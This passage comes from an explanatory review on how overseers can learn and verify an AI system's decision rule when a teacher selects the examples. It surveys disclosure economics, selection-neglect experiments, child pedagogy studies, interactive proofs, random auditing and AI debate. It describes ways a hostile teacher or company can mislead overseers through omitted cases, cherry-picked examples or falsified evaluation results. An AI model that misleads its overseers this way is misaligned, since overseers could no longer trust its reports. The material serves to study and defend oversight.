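The overseer can't tell from the examples which of these happened, but the cause affects which cases are likely to be missing. A rule such as "show the clearest cases" leaves out the same cases whatever the overseer believes, while a teacher who wants to preserve a false belief leaves out the cases that would correct it.

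### Why hiding evidence does not always work

For decades, economists have studied teachers with their own aims, usually sellers who want buyers to think well of a product. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces the classic result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. If buyers know that a seller has evidence about its product, and can verify whatever the seller shows them, the seller ends up disclosing everything.

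Suppose each company has a safety score for its system, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, and can either publish its true score or say nothing. If buyers assumed that silent companies had an average score of 50, every company above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so once buyers realised this, every company above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers learn as much from silence as from a published score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

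Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when buyers do not know whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose a company has a score with probability $p$, and otherwise has never tested its system. Companies with scores below some threshold $t$ stay silent and hide among the untested ones. At the threshold, publishing must be worth exactly as much as silence, so $t$ is the average quality of all silent companies:

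$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot 50+p\cdot\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+p\cdot\frac{t}{100}}$$

If half of the companies have a score, $t$ is about 41. Companies that hide a score have an average quality of about 21, but buyers treat them as though their quality were 41. Buyers also undervalue the untested companies, whose average quality is 50. Even if 99 percent of companies have a score, those scoring below 9 can still hide their scores.

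Gao's seller can drop any test results it likes, and the buyer does not know how many there were. If there are many results, the seller can mislead more subtly by withholding some of them than by staying silent. Suppose a good system fails 10 percent of tests and a bad one fails 30 percent. A company that has run 1,000 tests on a bad system has about 700 passes and 300 failures. If it reports all the passes and only 78 of the failures, the buyer sees 778 genuine results with a failure rate of 10 percent, just as if the company had run 778 tests on a good system and reported them all. A buyer who knew that the company had run 1,000 tests would notice that 222 results were missing.

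Gao proves that this model has an equilibrium in which sellers either disclose everything or imitate the full data of a better product. Sellers with a lot of data about a bad product gain from imitation. Sellers with a good product or little data disclose everything, but the buyer still suspects them because he cannot distinguish them from the imitators. Imitation is more profitable when the buyer is more uncertain about how much data the seller has.

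Overseers are usually in the position of Gao's buyer. They can rerun an example to confirm that it is genuine, but that doesn't show how many other decisions the software passed over. Gao makes the same point about regulators, who find it easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

### When the receiver expects selection

A limit on the length of the lesson gives a teacher another way to hide evidence, because nobody can object to missing results if the rules allow only one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a receiver who knows that a result is the best of several can even learn more from it than from a random one.

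Suppose a test measures a system's quality, which is 0 for bad systems and 2 for good ones, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who will tolerate accepting 5 percent of bad systems can set the threshold for a single test at 1.64, which rejects 36 percent of good ones. Now suppose the company that built the system runs ten tests and submits the best result. An evaluator who knows this can raise the threshold to 2.57, which still accepts 5 percent of bad systems but rejects only 3.5 percent of good ones. The error rate falls because the best of ten results varies less than a single result (a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1), and the evaluator can correct for its higher average.

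Other kinds of error reverse the result. Suppose errors can only raise a score, average 1, and become exponentially rarer as they get larger. At the same 5 percent rate, an evaluator who sees one random result rejects 63 percent of good systems, and one who sees the best of ten rejects 68 percent. This is because the best of ten varies more than a single result. Selection also removes the low scores, which are the most useful here because any score below 2 must come from a bad system.

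In the working-paper version, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) give an exact condition for when selection helps the evaluator if a single result is submitted. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the error is below $x$. Running more tests and submitting the best result always helps the evaluator if the graph of $\log(-\log F(x))$ bends downwards (is concave), and always harms the evaluator if it bends upwards. If the graph is a straight line, as it is for Gumbel-distributed errors, selection makes no difference. With several submitted results, a stronger condition of the same kind determines whether selection helps.

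These findings compare one selected result with one random result. An evaluator who could see all ten would do at least as well as with either. The evaluator must also know how many tests the company ran. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten results for a random one, and leaves the bar at 1.64, will accept 40 percent of bad systems. The working paper finds that uncertainty about the number of tests tends to harm the evaluator. It also finds that selection can help even an evaluator who is unaware of it and would otherwise reject almost everything, because the number of good systems accepted can rise by more than the number of bad ones.

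The company in this example always wants a higher rating. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender who also cares about the truth but wants the receiver to act slightly differently than the receiver would choose to. The sender has many true but imprecise facts and can pass on only one. A small difference in aims is enough to make the sender choose an extreme fact. If the receiver took facts at face value, a sender who wanted a slightly higher action would pick a slightly high fact. The receiver would allow for that, so the sender would have to pick a higher one, and so on until the sender was choosing from the extremes.

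The receiver expects the sender to choose facts that suit its own aims and corrects for this, so the receiver's conclusion is unbiased on average but less precise. Suppose a sender who knows the truth has 1,000 facts whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The fact closest to the truth is typically off by about a thousandth. If the sender instead passes on the highest fact, the receiver's estimate has a standard error of about 0.35 even after the best correction. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a receiver may prefer a poorly informed sender with the same aims to an expert with different ones. A sender that can commit to a selection rule in advance will choose the most representative fact even when its aims differ from the receiver's.

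In all of these models, the receiver only needs to estimate one quantity, such as quality. The receiver can correct for selection because they know whether it makes the estimate too high or too low. When the receiver is learning a concept, the missing cases could differ from the visible ones in many ways, and the receiver may not know which differences matter.

### How people reason about evidence they cannot see

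The experiments in the rest of this section used numbers, toys and maps, and none involved an AI system. They show how people treat missing evidence in general, not how overseers treat missing decisions by a neural network.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for a selection rule they know. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Before starting, participants had to answer questions that checked their understanding of this rule.

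In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and the sensible assumption was 70 for each, which makes the average of all six numbers 110. The average of the visible numbers alone was 130. People's average answer was 119. A control group had the same information but saw all of it on the screen, with a 70 for each hidden number alongside the same four numbers. Their average answer was 110.

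Enke measured each person's error on a scale from 0 for a correct inference to 1 for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Across eight tasks, people who had to infer the hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. This error is *selection neglect*, treating selected examples as a random sample. Among people who used a stable strategy, 87 percent corrected either fully or not at all. A warning about how software selects examples may therefore be enough for some overseers and have no effect on others.

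Further versions of the experiment suggest that many people never thought about the hidden numbers:

- In one version, the computer chose which numbers to hide at random, so there was no bias to correct. People only had to count each hidden number as 100, but many still averaged the visible ones.
- In another, a reminder on the screen to consider the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half.
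- Simpler visible numbers, such as four 130s instead of 150, 104, 148 and 114, reduced the neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, although the hidden numbers were equally easy to infer in both cases.

The last result suggests that complicated examples may leave overseers with less attention for what is missing. People who had already done six tasks and seen the correct answers neglected the hidden numbers as much as people who had not.

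The computer in Enke's experiment followed a fixed rule, but the senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) were people who could choose to withhold information. In theory, receivers should assume the worst when a sender is silent, which should lead senders to disclose what they know. Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so those who withheld information were often right to expect a benefit.

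Feedback may have helped more in this game because it shows people directly that silence tends to mean bad news. In Enke's tasks, people saw only that their estimate was too high or too low, and had to work out why.

*Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) describes another problem in a theoretical model, where the receiver knows nothing about how the sender chooses its messages and judges them only by a record of past messages and what turned out to be true. If the sender's behaviour is fixed, a longer record is always better for the receiver. But if the sender can adapt, a very long record lets it predict the receiver's beliefs closely and reveal no more than it has to. With a shorter record, the receiver may by chance come to distrust the messages, so the sender often has to make them more informative. In many such problems, the receiver does best with a record of limited length.

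### Teachers who leave things out

When a teacher shows only part of the evidence, good reasoning can lead learners to the wrong conclusion. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschool children a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. For one group, an adult said "This is how my toy works!" and pulled a tube to make it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then said she had to stop and left to do something else. For a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then encouraged all the children to find out how the toy worked.

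| Average per child | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accidental discovery | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found (out of 3) | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Different kinds of action tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Seconds spent playing | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |

Children who had the full lesson found fewer of the other functions than children in any other group, including those who had seen nothing. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because the adult used the same words and actions. The only difference was that the children had another explanation for why she had shown just one function.

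Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the same model of helpful teaching under which the overseer's confidence in the wrong loan rule rose from 80 to 91 percent. Children who trusted the adult could infer that she would have shown them any other function the toy had, whereas an accidental squeak is no evidence about its other functions. The learner forms a false belief right away, and the lasting harm may be that they stop looking. An overseer who thinks a set of examples is complete has little reason to test the system on anything else.

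In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after seeing the adult teach another adult. This makes sense if children assume that other children know about as much as they do. A lesson for adults might leave out what adults already know. An overseer who reads a demonstration prepared for customers or engineers should not assume it covers everything an overseer needs.

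Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found the same pattern in 77 American two-year-olds. The pattern may depend on the style of teaching, though. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* points to evidence that teachers can teach through open-ended questions without discouraging children from exploring further.

Children can also judge a teacher less favorably for leaving things out. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Gweon's group in which six- and seven-year-olds saw a puppet demonstrate one function of a toy. The toy had only that function for some children and three more for others. The demonstration was the same, but children rated the puppet lower when it had left out the other three functions. When the puppet later demonstrated one function of a new toy, these children explored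 the new toy more widely than the others did.

Gweon and Asaba then had children rate one puppet that showed every function and another that left out three. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the puppet that left out functions a lower rating, whichever puppet they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete lesson first. Four-year-olds chose correctly when they saw both lessons and had to pick the better teacher. The younger children seem to have recognised the omission only when they had a better lesson to compare it with.

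In all these experiments, the children could recognise an omission because they already knew what the toy could do before they judged the teacher. The preschoolers in the earlier experiment didn't know this, and an overseer who relies on chosen examples to learn what a system does is in the same position. The overseer could still check the teacher on a few cases where they already know the answer, and use the results to decide how much to trust its other lessons.

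### People who mislead without lying

Adults readily mislead others with true statements. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) asked 96 students how they would respond in situations where the truth was awkward. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas after winning $2,000 at poker and losing $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Across all the situations, 37 percent of the answers were true but misleading, such as mentioning only the poker winnings. Another 37 percent were the full truth, 15 percent were uninformative and 10 percent were lies.

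The researchers then had people play pirates who had to hide which of four treasure maps was genuine. The pirate gave an explorer a hint by marking a few places where there really was treasure. A misleading hint traced the shape of one false map, while an uninformative one fitted all four maps equally well. People chose misleading hints less often when the hints also ruled out some of the false maps, because that gave away too much.

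In the first experiment, with 120 students, the number of the pirate's crew that the explorer believed to be deceptive made no difference. In the second, the researchers made the explorer's attitude more obvious by telling participants that the explorer thought the hint came from either a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people whose answers they analysed chose misleading hints far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. The explorer was hypothetical, so the experiment shows how people choose hints but not how well the hints work. Trust makes a misleading lesson effective, and this result suggests that it also makes people more willing to give one.

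Ransom and colleagues model such a sender with the formula for a helpful teacher, but make the exponent $\alpha$ negative, so the sender favours the examples that leave the receiver least confident in the truth. In the loan system with $\alpha=-1$, a teacher hiding the rule "A and B" leaves out the job-only applicant 42 percent of the time, and one hiding the rule "A" does so 28 percent of the time. An overseer who is certain that the teacher is hostile will therefore give "A" a probability of 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for one who thinks the software chose at random. No negative value of $\alpha$ brings the probability for a hostile teacher below 71 percent.

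An overseer who thinks the teacher is equally likely to be helpful or hostile ends up at exactly 80 percent, because the two possibilities cancel out. The three decisions should raise this overseer's probability that the teacher is hostile from 50 to 61 percent. But even an overseer who completely distrusts the teacher still finds "A" the most probable rule, because they started out thinking it much more likely than "A and B". To correct the mistake, the overseer has to see what the system does with an applicant who has a job but no savings.

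## How an overseer can check what was taught

The overseer can find that applicant by drawing applicants at random, without knowing which kind is missing. Someone who wrongly believes that a job is enough will mispredict a quarter of all applicants, so eleven random draws will expose the mistake 96 percent of the time. This works regardless of what made the lesson misleading, because the teacher doesn't choose which applicants are drawn.

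### Predicting cases drawn at random

In such a test, the overseer writes down a prediction for each case before seeing the system's decision. If the predictions are wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases, the probability of $n$ correct ones in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

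For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exact expression gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 cases. An overseer who is wrong on at least 1 percent of cases has at most a 5 percent chance of getting all 299 right. In this sense, a perfect score gives 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1 percent.

The bound does not require a model of the learner or a concept class. In the earlier example of a cut-off with an exception for applicants 700 to 710, 299 random draws would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those eleven applicants.

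People also make slips. An overseer who knows the rule but presses the wrong key once in a hundred cases would pass a test that allows no mistakes only 5 percent of the time. Allowing one mistake raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473. An overseer who fails needs fresh cases for the next attempt, and has to count the attempts, because someone with a disagreement rate of exactly 1 percent has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

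Researchers have given people much shorter tests of this kind. Qian and Unhelkar's participants predicted 20 actions for each robot, and even a perfect score on 20 random cases would only bound the disagreement rate below 14 percent. Researchers can use tests of that size to compare lessons, but not to certify that an overseer knows a system well.

An overseer can also score highly by projecting their own beliefs onto the model. If a classifier mislabels one dog in a thousand, an overseer who expects it to recognise every dog would pass the 299-case test 74 percent of the time, despite being unable to predict any of its mistakes. Bounding the disagreement rate on mistakes alone takes 299 mistakes, and finding that many means checking about 299,000 decisions against known correct answers.

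If the taught rule differs from the real one in one case in 100,000, it will pass the test 99.7 percent of the time. Ruling out a difference that rare would take about 300,000 predictions, or more than 800 hours at ten seconds each. A system that makes a million decisions a day would meet about ten such cases daily. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. Next year's applicants may be different, and an attacker who knows a trigger phrase will not choose inputs at random.

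Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast risk over many more queries. They estimate how likely a model is to misbehave on each query, even if it has not done so yet, and found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. If the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000, their method would forecast about one time in 60 for the worst query in 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

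Another approach is to sample more heavily where failures are common, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1 percent of the estimate for models that fail between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Both methods test the model automatically, so they don't require hundreds of thousands of human predictions. But somebody has to specify what counts as a failure, and both methods could miss an isolated exception unlike anything in the sample, because there would be no trend or cluster to follow.

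### Checking with less data than learning

Predicting random cases is the simplest example of an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with few resources checks a claim by a stronger prover that may be dishonest. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies when checking a rule takes less data than learning it from scratch. The saving can be very large if some rule in the class is known to fit perfectly. Learning to within 1 percent error from a class with VC dimension 1,000 takes on the order of 100,000 random examples, but checking a perfect rule proposed by someone else still takes 299.

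Checking is harder when the teacher admits that the rule is imperfect. Suppose the teacher says that a certain income cut-off matches 85 percent of a system's decisions and that no other cut-off does better. An overseer can use random cases to test the first claim but not the second. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by having the prover, here the teacher, supply evidence that every rule in the class must make many mistakes.

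To show that no income cut-off matches the system's decisions, the teacher can point to two groups, each making up 15 percent of applicants. The system approves everyone in the first group and rejects everyone in the second, although everyone in the second has a higher income. Any cut-off low enough to approve someone in the first group also approves everyone in the second, and any higher cut-off rejects everyone in the first. Every cut-off therefore gets at least one group entirely wrong. The overseer only has to check the sizes of the two groups by random sampling.

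When a rule consists of $d$ separate cut-offs, the verifier needs roughly $\sqrt d$ random examples to confirm that the rule's error is at most about twice the best possible, while learning such a rule takes roughly $d$. With 10,000 cut-offs, verification takes on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that verification needs at least about $\sqrt d$ random examples for classes of VC dimension $d$. For some classes, Goldwasser and colleagues found that verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

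*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which the company that owns a model does most of the testing. Estimating how often a model gives harmful answers to within one percentage point takes up to about 9,600 random cases. In the simplest version, the company evaluates all the cases and reports each result. The auditor then repeats a random selection. If the company falsified at least 1 percent of the results, an auditor who repeated 299 cases would catch it 95 percent of the time. More generally, for a margin of $g$, the company's work grows as $1/g^2$ but the auditor's only as $1/g$.

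If the results depend on human judgement, two honest raters may disagree. The method for this situation requires a margin of more than twice the average disagreement. Raters who give opposite answers in 3 percent of cases could not settle a dispute about a difference of less than 6 percentage points. These results are all theorems, so we can't tell from them how well human auditors would follow the procedures.

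### Asking one's own questions

An overseer who can run the system on any case doesn't have to wait for a random draw to include a rare exception. Finding a cut-off among 1,023 applicants takes ten questions this way, compared with two examples from a teacher, but the teacher can't leave out the case that matters because the overseer chooses which cases to test.

The overseer can choose a question by finding another rule that fits every example so far, then asking about a case where it disagrees with their current rule. After the misleading lesson about jobs and savings, for example, the rules "A" and "A and B" disagree about the missing applicant, so the overseer would ask about that applicant. If the overseer's list of possible rules includes the correct one, such questions will eventually eliminate all the others, regardless of who chose the earlier examples.

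The overseer may never think of the correct rule, though, and some rules are hard to find by testing cases. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers rules that each pick out a single case. Suppose an application form has 30 yes-or-no entries, which allows about a billion applications. The system follows one of two possible rules, each of which approves exactly one application, a different one for each rule. Someone who can only test applications learns nothing useful until they test one of those two, which takes about 360 million tests on average in random order.

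The teacher can also lie if the overseer has to ask it what the system would do. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols guards against this by including questions whose answers the verifier already knows from random examples. The prover can't tell which questions these are. If the teacher falsifies 5 percent of its answers, 59 hidden checks will catch it 95 percent of the time. The company must also freeze the system before seeing the questions, since otherwise it could change how the system handles just those cases.

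In Qian and Unhelkar's experiment, people learned about as well by asking their own questions about an AI system as they did from chosen examples. But the algorithm that chose those examples was designed to help, so the experiment doesn't test whether asking questions protects people from a misleading teacher.

### Letting chance choose the examples

An overseer who knows the selection rule can in principle correct for it, but Enke's experiment showed that many people don't. If the examples are selected at random, the overseer has no bias to correct.

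*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that a teacher with its own aims can benefit from giving up control. In the paper's main example, a proposer privately sees eight possible policies and puts one forward. A policy with value $x$ gives the proposer $x$ and the responder $2-x$, and rejection gives both nothing. The values are random, and small values are more common than large ones. Their average is 1, so a randomly chosen policy benefits both sides equally on average. The responder can judge the proposed policy only a quarter of the time.

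If the proposer always picked its favourite, the average value would be about 2.7, and the responder would lose 0.7 by accepting. A responder who can't judge the policy therefore has reason to be suspicious. In equilibrium, about 84 percent of the policies the proposer puts forward benefit both sides, but a responder who can't judge them accepts only 17 percent of the time. Including the times when the responder can judge the policy, the two sides agree 34 percent of the time.

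| How the policy is chosen | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer commits to mutually beneficial policies | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance chooses | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Both sides gain when the policy is chosen at random, because a responder who can't judge it can then safely accept it. The proposer would gain even more by committing to choose only mutually beneficial policies, but the responder would have to trust that commitment. Ali and colleagues prove that when suspicion leads to rejections, the proposer prefers random selection if the chance that the responder can judge the policy is low enough. By the same reasoning, a company with a mostly sound system may do better if a lottery picks the decisions it shows to a regulator. The company has no such incentive if its average decision would alarm the regulator.

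Asking for more examples is a less reliable remedy. If the responder can never judge the policies, requiring the proposer to offer two makes the responder willing to accept when up to six policies are available, rather than up to three. But in the example with eight policies and a responder who can sometimes judge them, asking for two lowers the rate of agreement from about a third to a quarter. A responder who accepts without being able to judge the policies has to pick one blindly, so the proposer has more reason to offer two that benefit only itself.

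To make random selection trustworthy, Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the test cases from a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the company has fixed the model. Anyone can then reconstruct the list of cases, and the company can't prepare for them. This is easiest when a public program generates the cases, but results on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones, especially for small groups of people. If the cases come from a log of past decisions, the company must also commit to the complete log before the draw. Otherwise, it could delete unwelcome decisions first.

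The model of cherry-picking is a theory about accepting proposals, not an experiment on learning. Random selection is also a slow way to teach, since a simple cut-off takes 299 draws. It makes more sense for the teacher to choose the lesson's examples and for the test's to be drawn at random.

### Teachers with opposing aims

When nobody can stop teachers from selecting their examples, an overseer may still learn the truth from two teachers who select in opposite directions. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience to believe the average is high and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If they show equally many, the audience sees an average of 6.5 instead of 5.

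Now suppose each advocate has 100 slots, each for a particular observation that the advocate can reveal or leave blank. The first advocate reveals about 20 nines and the second about 80 fours, so the average of everything revealed is about 5, which is correct. The nines now have less influence because they are rare. The average would be wrong if both advocates revealed the same number of observations.

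Cao and Sun prove that this works for more general evidence too. If $X$ is a random observation and both sides have equal opportunity, the audience's estimate settles at the number $c$ where

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\max(X-c,0)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\max(c-X,0)\bigr]$$

Each side reveals only the observations that pull the estimate its way, and the two pulls balance at the true average. The audience doesn't have to correct for selection, which is useful given how badly people do this. But the result requires several conditions:

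- Both sides must have large amounts of evidence from the same distribution. If one side's favourable evidence is typically twice as far from the truth as the other's, that side should have only a third of the slots.
- A side that withholds an observation must lose its slot. If it can give the space to something more favourable, both sides show only their most extreme evidence. With observations anywhere between 0 and 10, the estimate would then be 5 whatever the truth was.
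- The audience must accept a less precise answer. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, the variance of the estimate is 25 percent higher than with full disclosure.

The theory is about estimating an average, which is easier than learning a concept. A rival teacher can still help an overseer learn a concept, because one counterexample that the first teacher left out is enough to correct a false rule, however many other examples the first teacher shows. But the teachers won't reveal an exception that both want to hide or that neither has found.

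Canetti and colleagues give protocols for choosing the more accurate of two models when at least one of two rivals is honest. An overseer could use the same protocols to choose between two rivals' descriptions of an AI system. The overseer draws random cases and asks both rivals what the system decides in each. If they disagree about any, the overseer needs to run the system on only one disputed case, however many cases were drawn, and then believes whichever rival was right about it.

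A more elaborate protocol can settle disputes over errors too rare for random testing to find. Suppose a teacher says that a description is wrong in exactly 500 of about a million cases, with 300 errors in the first half of the list and 200 in the second. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The rival names a half with a false count, the teacher splits that count in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single case, which the overseer can check. The honest rival must know the correct count for every part of the list, which in general means examining all the cases.

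AI safety researchers have tested a looser version of this idea, called *debate*, on people. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A comparison group talked to a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

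The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with the single adviser is weaker. Based on the percentages, there were about 92 judgements in the debate group and 80 in the other, few enough that the gap between the final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this change was not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence that the judges had learned something general enough to apply to new cases, as an overseer must.

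Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model did not reliably work. Debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the weaker models did not improve by a similar amount in most settings.

These judges assessed facts about the world rather than the behaviour of an AI system. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier trials in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Those judges were in a position closer to that of an overseer who can't inspect a neural network directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges could also question either debater, which would let an overseer ask about a case that neither side had mentioned. To test whether debate helps people understand an AI system, researchers could have the debaters argue about what rule the system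 follows, then ask the judges to predict its decisions on new cases drawn at random.
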